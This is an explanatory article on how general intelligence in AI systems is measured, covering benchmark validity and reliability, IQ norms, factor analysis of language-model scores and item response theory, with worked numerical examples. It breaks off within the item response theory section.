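# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems: psychometric, algorithmic and adaptive tests and their limits

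## What it takes to measure intelligence

Research on measuring general intelligence in artificial intelligence (AI) systems draws on psychology, statistics and computer science. It aims to find out how capable a system is across tasks in general, rather than at chess or translation alone, and where possible to place machines and people on the same scale. Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century. The work on machines is newer, and researchers still disagree about what "intelligence" should mean.

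Most current results come from language models, programs trained to predict the next word in a text. With enough training data and enough parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), such a program can answer questions, write code and do mathematics. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If a model answers 90% of the questions on a benchmark correctly, the practical problem is what would justify concluding that it is generally intelligent.

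In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. A model that does well on a set of mathematics problems, for example, gets credit for mathematical reasoning. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers originally developed such benchmarks to move away from broad claims about general intelligence and towards narrow, well-defined problems. Yet they now make those broad claims again, based on the benchmarks.

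### From a score to a claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate the step from a score to a claim about ability with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems, the 75% score is a measurement. Reading it as proficiency in competition mathematics is an interpretation, and "the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert" is a further claim. A more modest claim is that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Anyone can check this by giving the system the questions and counting correct answers, and the Olympiad score is decent evidence for it because the problems use similar techniques. Expert reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either. A claim needs more evidence the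 further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a score too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

Mathematical reasoning is an example of a *construct*, an attribute that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. A teacher can see a pupil answer "56" to the question "what is 7 times 8?" but cannot see the arithmetical ability behind the answer. The question is an *item*, and two hundred such items with a point for each right answer would make a small benchmark. A *latent variable* is the statistical counterpart of a construct, an unobserved quantity inferred from a pattern of observed scores. If pupils who do well at addition also tend to do well at multiplication and fractions, a statistician can fit a model in which a single hidden number per pupil accounts for the pattern. The fit does not show what that number represents,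 and it might be reading ability if all the items were word problems.

Test designers have to define the construct before they write any items. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, borrows a four-level scheme from social science. The top level is the background concept, meaning everything people associate with a word like "reasoning". The second is one explicit definition, the third is the instrument (here the benchmark), and the fourth is the measurements. Designers can easily skip the definition and go straight to the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none.

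*Reliability* is the consistency of a score across repeated or equivalent measurements. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams for a bag of flour now and 430 a minute later is unreliable. A language model's score can also vary, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 items that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The items form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of items right. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counted a family as correct only if the model was right on four attempts at each of its four variants.

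It is worth doing the arithmetic on that drop. If a model with 97% accuracy scattered its errors at random over items and attempts, it would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time, since $0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$. The observed figure is much higher. So the errors cluster: the models fail some families repeatedly and get most of the others right every time. (Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" for being consistently *correct*, which is more demanding than the usual sense. A model that misses the same item on every attempt has a perfectly consistent score on it.)

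A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a scale that always shows 70 grams too much. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, in wording that follows the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (AERA et al., 2014). A history exam in tiny print would give stable scores, but it would have poor construct validity because the scores would partly measure eyesight. AI benchmarks can have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found cases in which benchmarks with a similar format correlated more strongly with one another than with benchmarks that carried the same concept label. A high score could also reflect memory if the model met the questions during training.

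### Relative scores and fixed standards

A bare 90% means little until one knows what to compare it with, and there are two quite different ways of comparing.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, compares a person with other people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, the norm group, and rescale the results. For adults, as the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo explains in *AI Evaluation* (2016), the scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If $x$ is someone's raw score, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norm group's raw scores, then

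$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \cdot \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

Suppose a person gets 52 items right on a test where the norm group averaged 40 with a standard deviation of 6. That score is two standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 130. If the norm group had averaged 46 with the same standard deviation, the same score would give an IQ of 115.

The alternative is to compare the score with a fixed standard. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an ASCD article for teachers, the education researcher James Popham gives the example of a teacher who tests pupils on a representative sample from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list, regardless of how the other pupils did. Popham points out that the same 90% could put the pupil at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile of a norm group. He also insists that no test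 is relative or absolute in itself, since one can interpret the same answers either way.

Fixed standards have their own difficulty because someone must describe the domain clearly enough to draw a fair sample from it. A spelling test can sample from a list of words, but there is no list of "easy tasks", so the choice of items shapes the result. Kelly and colleagues kept an original item only if at least one of five models got it wrong in testing and at least three of four people solved it. A model's score of 97% on the remaining items therefore doesn't estimate how it would do on easy tasks in general.

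Measuring intelligence relative to a population is even more problematic for machines. Engineers have sometimes used the term "machine intelligence quotient", but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argued that the notion makes no sense. An IQ presupposes a population of individuals of one species at a given stage of development. Artificial systems have no species and form no homogeneous sample, so it is unclear which machines to average over. This makes it hard to meet the professional rule, quoted in the testing course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, that norms "should refer to clearly described populations".

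Suppose ten models average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and one of them scores 80, which gives it a machine IQ of 115. A developer then releases ten nearly identical versions of a stronger model, each of which scores 90. The average of the twenty is 80, so the IQ of the model that scored 80 falls to 100, although neither the model nor the test has changed. Its IQ therefore depends on whether the ten versions count as ten individuals or as one. Biology more or less settles what counts as an individual for humans, but there is no comparable criterion for software.

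One could instead score the machine against human norms, which yields a definite number. This is usually what newspapers mean when they report that a chatbot has "an IQ of 120". But it assumes that the test items draw on the same ability in machines as in people, and Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists worked out the relation between items and abilities only on humans.

### The test taker and its environment

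It can also be unclear what exactly is taking the test. A language model on its own receives text and produces text. An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings, usually over many steps, and gets a response each time. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a *harness*, software that supplies memory, tools and the format of the model's inputs and outputs. The harness can change a score a great deal. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, a model with a calculator in its harness can simply call the calculator, while a model without one has to work through the digits. Because the score reflects the model and harness together, testers who want to measure the model alone have to remove as much of the harness as they can. Kelly and colleagues did this by allowing one question, one answer and no tools.

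Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a test as a loop between an agent and an environment. In each cycle $i$, the environment delivers a reward $r_i$ (a number between 0 and 1) and an observation $o_i$, and the agent responds with an action $a_i$. The whole test is a sequence $r_1 o_1 a_1 r_2 o_2 a_2 \dots$ In their example, a chimpanzee faces three buttons and three cells, and a ball appears in one of the cells at random. If the chimpanzee presses the button for that cell, it gets a banana, which is a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing.

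Over 30 presses a chimpanzee that always chose correctly would earn 30 bananas, and one that pressed at random would earn 10 on average. Now take one that presses at random nine times and then catches on. It can expect $3 + 21 = 24$. Nobody has explained the rules to it, so the total reflects both how quickly it learned and how well it plays afterwards. The standard way to score an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected total reward,

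$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. The loop needs no shared language, which is why it suits animals, and it fits software just as well. For a programming agent the observation might be an error message, the action an edit to the code, and the reward a 1 when the finished program passes its checks.

The Turing test, the best-known proposal for testing machines, does not fit the loop easily because it contains no rewards. In the test, which grew out of a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it measures humanity rather than intelligence and that it gives only a pass or fail instead of a score.

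The share of judges a machine fools can be treated as a score on the Turing test, but it depends on the judges' skill and the length of the chat. At a 2014 event in London, a chatbot called Eugene convinced 33% of 30 judges in five-minute chats, and the organiser, who had set the bar at 30%, declared the test passed. The score is also capped at the human level, because the best possible result is to be indistinguishable from a person. A machine far more capable than any human could do no better than an average person, and would have to hide its advantages to do even that. Hernández-Orallo says in Turing's defence that he offered the game as a philosophical device and never meant it as a practical instrument.

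### Tasks and abilities

The Turing test has faults, but it is meant to measure something general. Most AI evaluation is not, and Hernández-Orallo traces this to two old definitions of the field. John McCarthy, one of its founders, called AI the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky, another founder, described it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers have mostly followed Minsky, so they test how well systems perform particular tasks.

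Task-oriented evaluation is comparatively simple. Take a set of tasks $M$, give each task $\mu$ a weight $p(\mu)$, with weights that add up to 1, and average the system's expected results $R$:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)].$$

How two systems rank can depend on how their task scores are combined. A system that scores 0.9 at translation and 0.1 at planning ties with one that scores 0.5 at both if the two tasks count equally. If translation has a weight of 0.8 and planning 0.2, the first system wins by 0.74 to 0.5. If each system is judged by its worst task, the second wins by 0.5 to 0.1.

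Ability-oriented evaluation aims to measure the abilities behind a system's results. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. In the vocabulary above, tasks are instruments and abilities are constructs. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. A system can also get good results without the ability. The simplest way is what Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch", a program that recognises which problem it is facing and runs a ready-made solution. Such a program could answer 90% of a benchmark's questions and still be unable to answer a newly written one.

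The distinction between capability and performance is easy to overlook. The paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, has "capabilities" in its title, but Hernández-Orallo, one of its many co-authors, remarks on a personal web page that the benchmark measured only performance.

An ability that covered all cognitive tasks would be general intelligence. Researchers have tried to make that idea exact in five main ways:

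- General intelligence is the general factor, the latent variable that accounts for the positive correlations among different mental tests in a population.
- It is a latent ability, which one estimates from a test taker's right and wrong answers together with the properties of the items.
- It is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.
- It is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the experience and prior knowledge it uses.
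- It is a profile of several abilities, each of which has its own fixed scale for how much of that ability an item demands.

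## General intelligence as a common factor in test scores

The oldest of these ideas dates from 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at picturing rotated shapes and remembering strings of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) The pattern appears in many cultures, and researchers have also reported it in orangutans, dogs and deer.

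Spearman proposed that a single latent variable, *g* for general intelligence, influences scores on all mental tests. Researchers have recently begun looking for *g* in language models, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. They mostly find a common factor in the scores, as in human scores, and it is often stronger. Whether this factor amounts to general intelligence is harder to establish, and psychologists haven't settled the question even for people.

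### The one-factor model

Let $x_j$ be someone's score on test $j$, rescaled so that scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The model is

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $g$ is the person's level on the general factor, rescaled in the same way. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on $g$. The last term, $\varepsilon_j$, covers everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that the $\varepsilon_j$ terms are unrelated to $g$ and to one another. Two tests can therefore correlate only through $g$, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

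Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, vocabulary and rotation at 0.63, and arithmetic and rotation at 0.56. In practice researchers see only the correlations and work backwards. For vocabulary,

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81.$$

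A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that $g$ accounts for. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. According to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in human samples.

Three tests are too few to check the model, because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. With four tests, it has only four loadings to fit six correlations, so it predicts that $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$. If two of the tests share something besides $g$, such as a lot of reading, the equality fails and the analyst has to add another factor. For this reason, standard models of human intelligence put several broad abilities beneath $g$.

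Many AI studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. This summarises the data without assuming a hidden cause. Kearns points out that it amounts to a factor model with the error term set to zero, so a quirk in one benchmark's answer format is counted as capability. With the three correlations above, the first principal component captures 76% of the variance, while the factor that generated them accounts for 65%.

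### The pattern in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 across 591 models and 12 tests, with every correlation positive. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average of 0.79 among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a public leaderboard from July 2026.

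Part of the gap between models and people probably comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so benchmarks can be very long, and long tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median of 300 items, and among the six shortest, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard family of IQ tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

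With correlations this high, one dimension can summarise most of the differences between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found this in 77 models that had only been pretrained on text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found it in models released between 2023 and 2025. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found a weaker version of this pattern in a more varied set of benchmarks.

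| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% of variance | Two, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% of variance | One, for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% of variance | Top three reach about 97% |
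| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | About half of variance | One borderline |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of common variance | Four, the next with 16% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of variance | None above the usual threshold |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Factor analysis | 74.5% of common variance | None under the main rule |

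The percentages are not directly comparable. "Common variance" is only the part that the extracted factors jointly explain, so a factor extracted alone would have 100% of it by construction. (Zhu's 74.5% comes from a solution with three factors, although the rule Zhu had chosen in advance supported only one.)

### Whether one factor is enough

Inferring a general ability from these results requires arguing that a single factor accounts for the correlations, that this factor reflects a single cause inside the models, and that the cause is an ability that extends beyond the tests in the battery. Each step is open to dispute.

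Studies disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic" and described three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models given *instruction tuning*, extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). This is hard to explain if a single ability underlies all the scores. But the study covered 29 models, a small sample for 27 tasks, and its three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

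Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, expected to find four abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, but their planned model failed. They instead found a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The number of factors found depends largely on the rule for when to stop extracting them. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than one would expect from random data of the same size. With few models, random data can produce large factors by chance, so small but real factors fail the test. Finding one factor therefore doesn't show that there is only one.

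To look for further structure, Krakauer removed the general dimension and correlated what was left of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation. But the average would be about −1/4 whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general dimension, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to nearly zero. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still had a clear positive correlation with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53).

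Epoch AI's second dimension is easier to interpret. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The dimension was barely distinguishable from noise, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

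### One factor without one cause

Even if one factor fit the test scores perfectly, that wouldn't show that a single thing inside the test takers produces it. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, made this objection to Spearman in 1916.

In Thomson's *sampling model*, the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. Say there are 100 elements, people differ equally on each, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Vocabulary uses a random 81 of them and arithmetic a random 64. On average the two tests share $0.81 \times 64 = 51.84$ elements, and their correlation is that overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

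$$r = \frac{51.84}{\sqrt{81 \times 64}} = \frac{51.84}{72} = 0.72.$$

If mental rotation uses 49 elements, the other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, exactly as in Spearman's model with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. So we cannot tell from the correlations which account is right, however much data of the same kind we collect.

Something similar could happen in language models. Learning to predict text might give a model thousands of small skills, and a broad benchmark would test a large share of them. Scores on two such benchmarks would correlate strongly because they test many of the same skills, even without any general ability.

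*Mutualism*, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, gets to the same place by another route. In this theory abilities help one another to grow, as when reading adds to a child's knowledge and the knowledge makes further reading easier. In a minimal version with two abilities, each one ends up at its own limit $K$ plus a fraction $m$ of the other:

$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1.$$

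If the limits are independent of each other and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$. When $m = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.55, even though there was no general factor at the start.

Krakauer distinguishes two things that are often confused because both are called g. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity in a set of test scores, and psychological g is a real capacity that causes that regularity. In Thomson's model and in mutualism, psychometric g exists without psychological g. There is good evidence for psychometric g in people. It predicts job performance and educational attainment, and Krakauer cites work in which the general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95. This evidence is also consistent with Thomson's explanation, since two batteries that each sample most of the elements would agree closely too.

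A common factor in AI benchmark scores could come from how developers spend their money, an explanation with no close human counterpart. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that only look different, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world their common cause would be the developer's budget rather than a property of the model's mind. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness dimension weak evidence for the contingent view, and the large sums developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence.

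### Size, release date and copied models

The models in these studies also differ in obvious ways, most clearly in size, that could raise all their scores together. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models built by the same method, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

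Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size. When a statistical model included parameter count and rescaled the scores to allow for chance and the 100% ceiling, the 72% factor split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come from the scale of the scores. Kearns's more direct test supports a weaker claim. Subtracting the performance expected from size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, roughly the human level.

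It is also debatable whether the effect of size should be subtracted at all. If larger networks are generally more capable, then size is one of the causes of general ability, and subtracting its effect removes part of what the tests are meant to measure. Ilić and Gignac take roughly this view and compare parameter count to the density of neurons in a brain. Size would be a confounder if it raised scores without raising general ability, for example by letting a model memorise more of the material that the tests draw on. Correlations between size and scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

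Release date raises the same problem. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so in a sample that runs from 2023 to 2025, the newer models do better than the older ones on nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so it could be zero. A large common dimension remains in both cases. Zhu adds that the trend contains real progress, so removing it also removes some of that progress from the data.

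Factor analysis assumes a population of separate individuals, which is as doubtful for language models as it was for a machine IQ. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and upload it under a new name, and developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Suppose a sample contains fifty slightly altered copies of each of two original models. It has 100 members but, in effect, only two data points. If one original is better at everything, every correlation between tests will be close to 1, because a line through two points always fits perfectly.

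Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates by comparing scores, names and parameter counts, which left 591. Less strict filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. This suggests that near-copies had little effect on the findings. Filtering does less to address the deeper dependence that Krakauer describes, which is that developers train almost all these models on overlapping internet text and optimise them for the same well-known benchmarks.

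### What a factor leaves out

A factor describes differences within a particular group of test takers, so, like an IQ, it can change when the group does. Suppose the variance of $g$ falls to a quarter of its former value because the sample now includes only leading models. The correlation between the vocabulary and arithmetic tests becomes

$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{(0.81 \times 0.25 + 0.19)(0.64 \times 0.25 + 0.36)}} \approx 0.40,$$

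down from 0.72, although both tests depend on $g$ exactly as before. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Perhaps models did become more specialised. But the first group had eight models and the second had four, which is far too few to tell.

An ability that all the models share equally doesn't show up at all, because it produces no differences. Nor does a factor say anything about level. Ten feeble models that score between 1% and 10% on every benchmark can have as strong a general factor as ten excellent ones. Ilić and Gignac accept this consequence. They follow a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai (2024) to use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold in AI systems, whereas most computer scientists use the term for human-level performance.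 On the factor definition, it makes little sense to ask whether one particular system, taken alone, is generally intelligent. Correlations need a group. (Scales with ability levels fixed in advance avoid this difficulty.)

Ilić and Gignac nevertheless call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, partly because the battery had no spatial tests and partly because they distinguish intelligence from *achievement*. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the ability to complete novel tasks, and achievement as what someone has already learned to do. They argue that the evidence is better for achievement or expertise in language models than for intelligence, because the models train on enormous amounts of text, much of it similar to the tests.

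A general factor in test scores isn't enough to show general intelligence, because differences in achievement can produce one too. If a hundred equally bright pupils studied the same textbooks for different numbers of hours, those who studied longest would do best in history, chemistry and French, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflected only study time. Distinguishing intelligence from achievement requires tasks that the test takers couldn't have prepared for. In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a test of this kind. Experts in human intelligence would write a new battery of IQ tests, and at the harder level of the challenge the machine would have to take them with its existing programming. Ilić and Gignac think that modern language models may partly meet this standard,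 since developers know that they shouldn't train on the tests. They also note that such models often fail to generalise what they have learned, and they leave the question open.

### The factor as a predictor

For many purposes, it may not matter what the factor is as long as it predicts something. Ruan and colleagues used their components to forecast how well GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, would perform as an agent. The forecast was accurate even though they had fitted it only on models weaker than GPT-3.5. Burnell and colleagues suggest that if a few dimensions explain most of the differences between models, testers can save money by dropping many of the tasks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Because of this agreement, it created its Capabilities Index, which gives each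 model a single score.

For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or agent tasks, Zhu tried to predict the models' scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors kept their small advantage under linear prediction methods, but the average predicted better under methods based on decision trees. A single index therefore predicts most of the variation in these scores, though it probably misses some further structure. Replacing Ruan and colleagues' components with proper factors may also help a little, but the improvement in Kearns's comparison could easily have been due to chance ($p = 0.64$).

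All of these predictions concern tests that resemble the ones already in the battery. Epoch AI suggests a harder test: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model has trained on it, and see whether it still correlates with the general dimension. It should if the general dimension is deep, but there is no particular reason to expect a correlation if the dimension is contingent. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, however, so they can't easily say what would count as unusual.

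## Ability estimated from item responses

*Item response theory* (IRT) starts from answers to individual items, whereas factor analysis usually starts from total scores, which give easy and hard items equal weight. IRT puts test takers and items on a single scale, with an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each item, and uses these to predict how likely a test taker is to get an item right. If the predictions are accurate, testers can compare two systems that answered different questions, which total scores don't allow.

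### The logistic models

In the simplest version, the *one-parameter logistic model*, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

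The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination* $a$, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A system at $\theta = 1$ answers an item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$ correctly with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, and a system at $\theta = -1$ does so with probability 0.18. If $a$ were only 0.3, the two probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.43, so their answers would be weak evidence about which system is stronger.

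On a multiple-choice item, even a hopeless system gets some answers right by luck. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor $c$, the guessing parameter:

$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

With four options and $c = 0.25$, the probability of a correct answer is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.82 \approx 0.86$ for the system at $\theta = 1$, and it rises from 0.18 to 0.39 for the system at $\theta = -1$.

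Discrimination also affects the ability estimate. Under the one-parameter model, two systems with the same number of right answers on the same test get the same estimate. Under the two-parameter model, right answers to more discriminating items count for more. Suppose a test has two items, both with $b = 0$, whose discriminations are 1.5 and 0.5. System A gets only the first right and system B only the second. Both score 50%, but the best-fitting abilities are about 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B.

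### How precise an estimate is

An ability estimated from two answers is nearly worthless, of course. *Fisher information* measures how much one answer to an item narrows down $\theta$. For the two-parameter model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P).$$

For the item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, the information at $\theta = 1$ is $2.25 \times 0.818 \times 0.182 \approx 0.34$. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate (its typical error) is roughly one over the square root of the total. A test of 30 such items gives these values:

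| Ability $\theta$ | Probability correct | Information per item | Standard error with 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.006 | 2.45 |

An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the test taker's ability, because that is when the outcome is most uncertain. This is why the items in some tests are chosen as the test proceeds. The system at $\theta = 4$ gets almost everything right, so its score hardly distinguishes it from a system at $\theta = 3$ or $\theta = 6$. Guessing also reduces information. With $c = 0.25$, the formula is more complicated, and the information at $\theta = 1$ falls from 0.34 to 0.24.

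### Fitting abilities and items together

So far we have assumed that the item parameters are known. In practice testers have only a table, with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. They have to estimate the abilities and the item parameters together, by looking for the values that make the table most probable.

One way to estimate abilities and item parameters together is to alternate between them, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Starting from rough guesses, the procedure holds the item parameters fixed and finds the best ability for each system, then holds those abilities fixed and finds the best parameters for each item. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The result isn't guaranteed to be the best fit overall, because the procedure can stop at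 a solution that is better only than similar ones.

The data also don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every discrimination by ten leaves the products $a(\theta - b)$ unchanged. The system at $\theta = 1$ facing the item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$ could therefore be placed at $\theta = 110$, with $a = 0.15$ and $b = 100$, and the probability would still be 0.82. Analysts choose a convention, often that the abilities in the sample have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 then means average for this sample, and it makes no sense to call a system at 2 twice as able as a system at 1.

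All three models assume that a single ability matters for every item. They also assume *local independence*, which means that for test takers of a given ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. A test taker at $\theta = 1$ should therefore get two items like the one above both right with probability $0.82 \times 0.82 \approx 0.67$. If both items ask about the same passage, and a system that misreads it fails both, the second answer adds little information about ability, but the formula still counts it in full. If a 30-item test is really 15 items asked twice, the standard error at $\theta = 1$ would appear to be 0.32 when it is actually 0.45.

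### Items that stronger systems get wrong

John Lalor and colleagues applied these methods to language systems in 2016. They built a test of textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and fitted the item parameters to answers from many people. They could then estimate a program's ability on the same scale as people's. Programs with high accuracy did not always have high estimated ability, because the estimate depended on which items they got right.

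In a 2016 paper and a longer one in 2019, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as test takers instead of people. The items were single data points. Some had negative estimated discrimination, meaning that more able systems were less likely to answer correctly. With $a = -1.5$ and $b = 0$, for example, a system at $\theta = 1$ has an 18% chance of a right answer and a system at $\theta = -1$ has an 82% chance. An obvious reason for such a pattern is that the answer marked as correct is wrong, and noisy or mislabelled data points did tend to have negative discrimination.

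Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a method for finding errors in answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses to a user is best, and the other three cover mathematics and science. Their version of IRT keeps $a$ positive but adds a fourth parameter, a ceiling $d$, which is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key:

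$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

An inverted item then has a ceiling of zero. For example, with $c = 0.8$, $d = 0$, $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, the probability of a correct answer falls from 65% at $\theta = -1$ to 15% at $\theta = 1$. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and ranked the items by how much better the model with $d = 0$ fit the answers. It fit better for 874 items, about 5% of the total.

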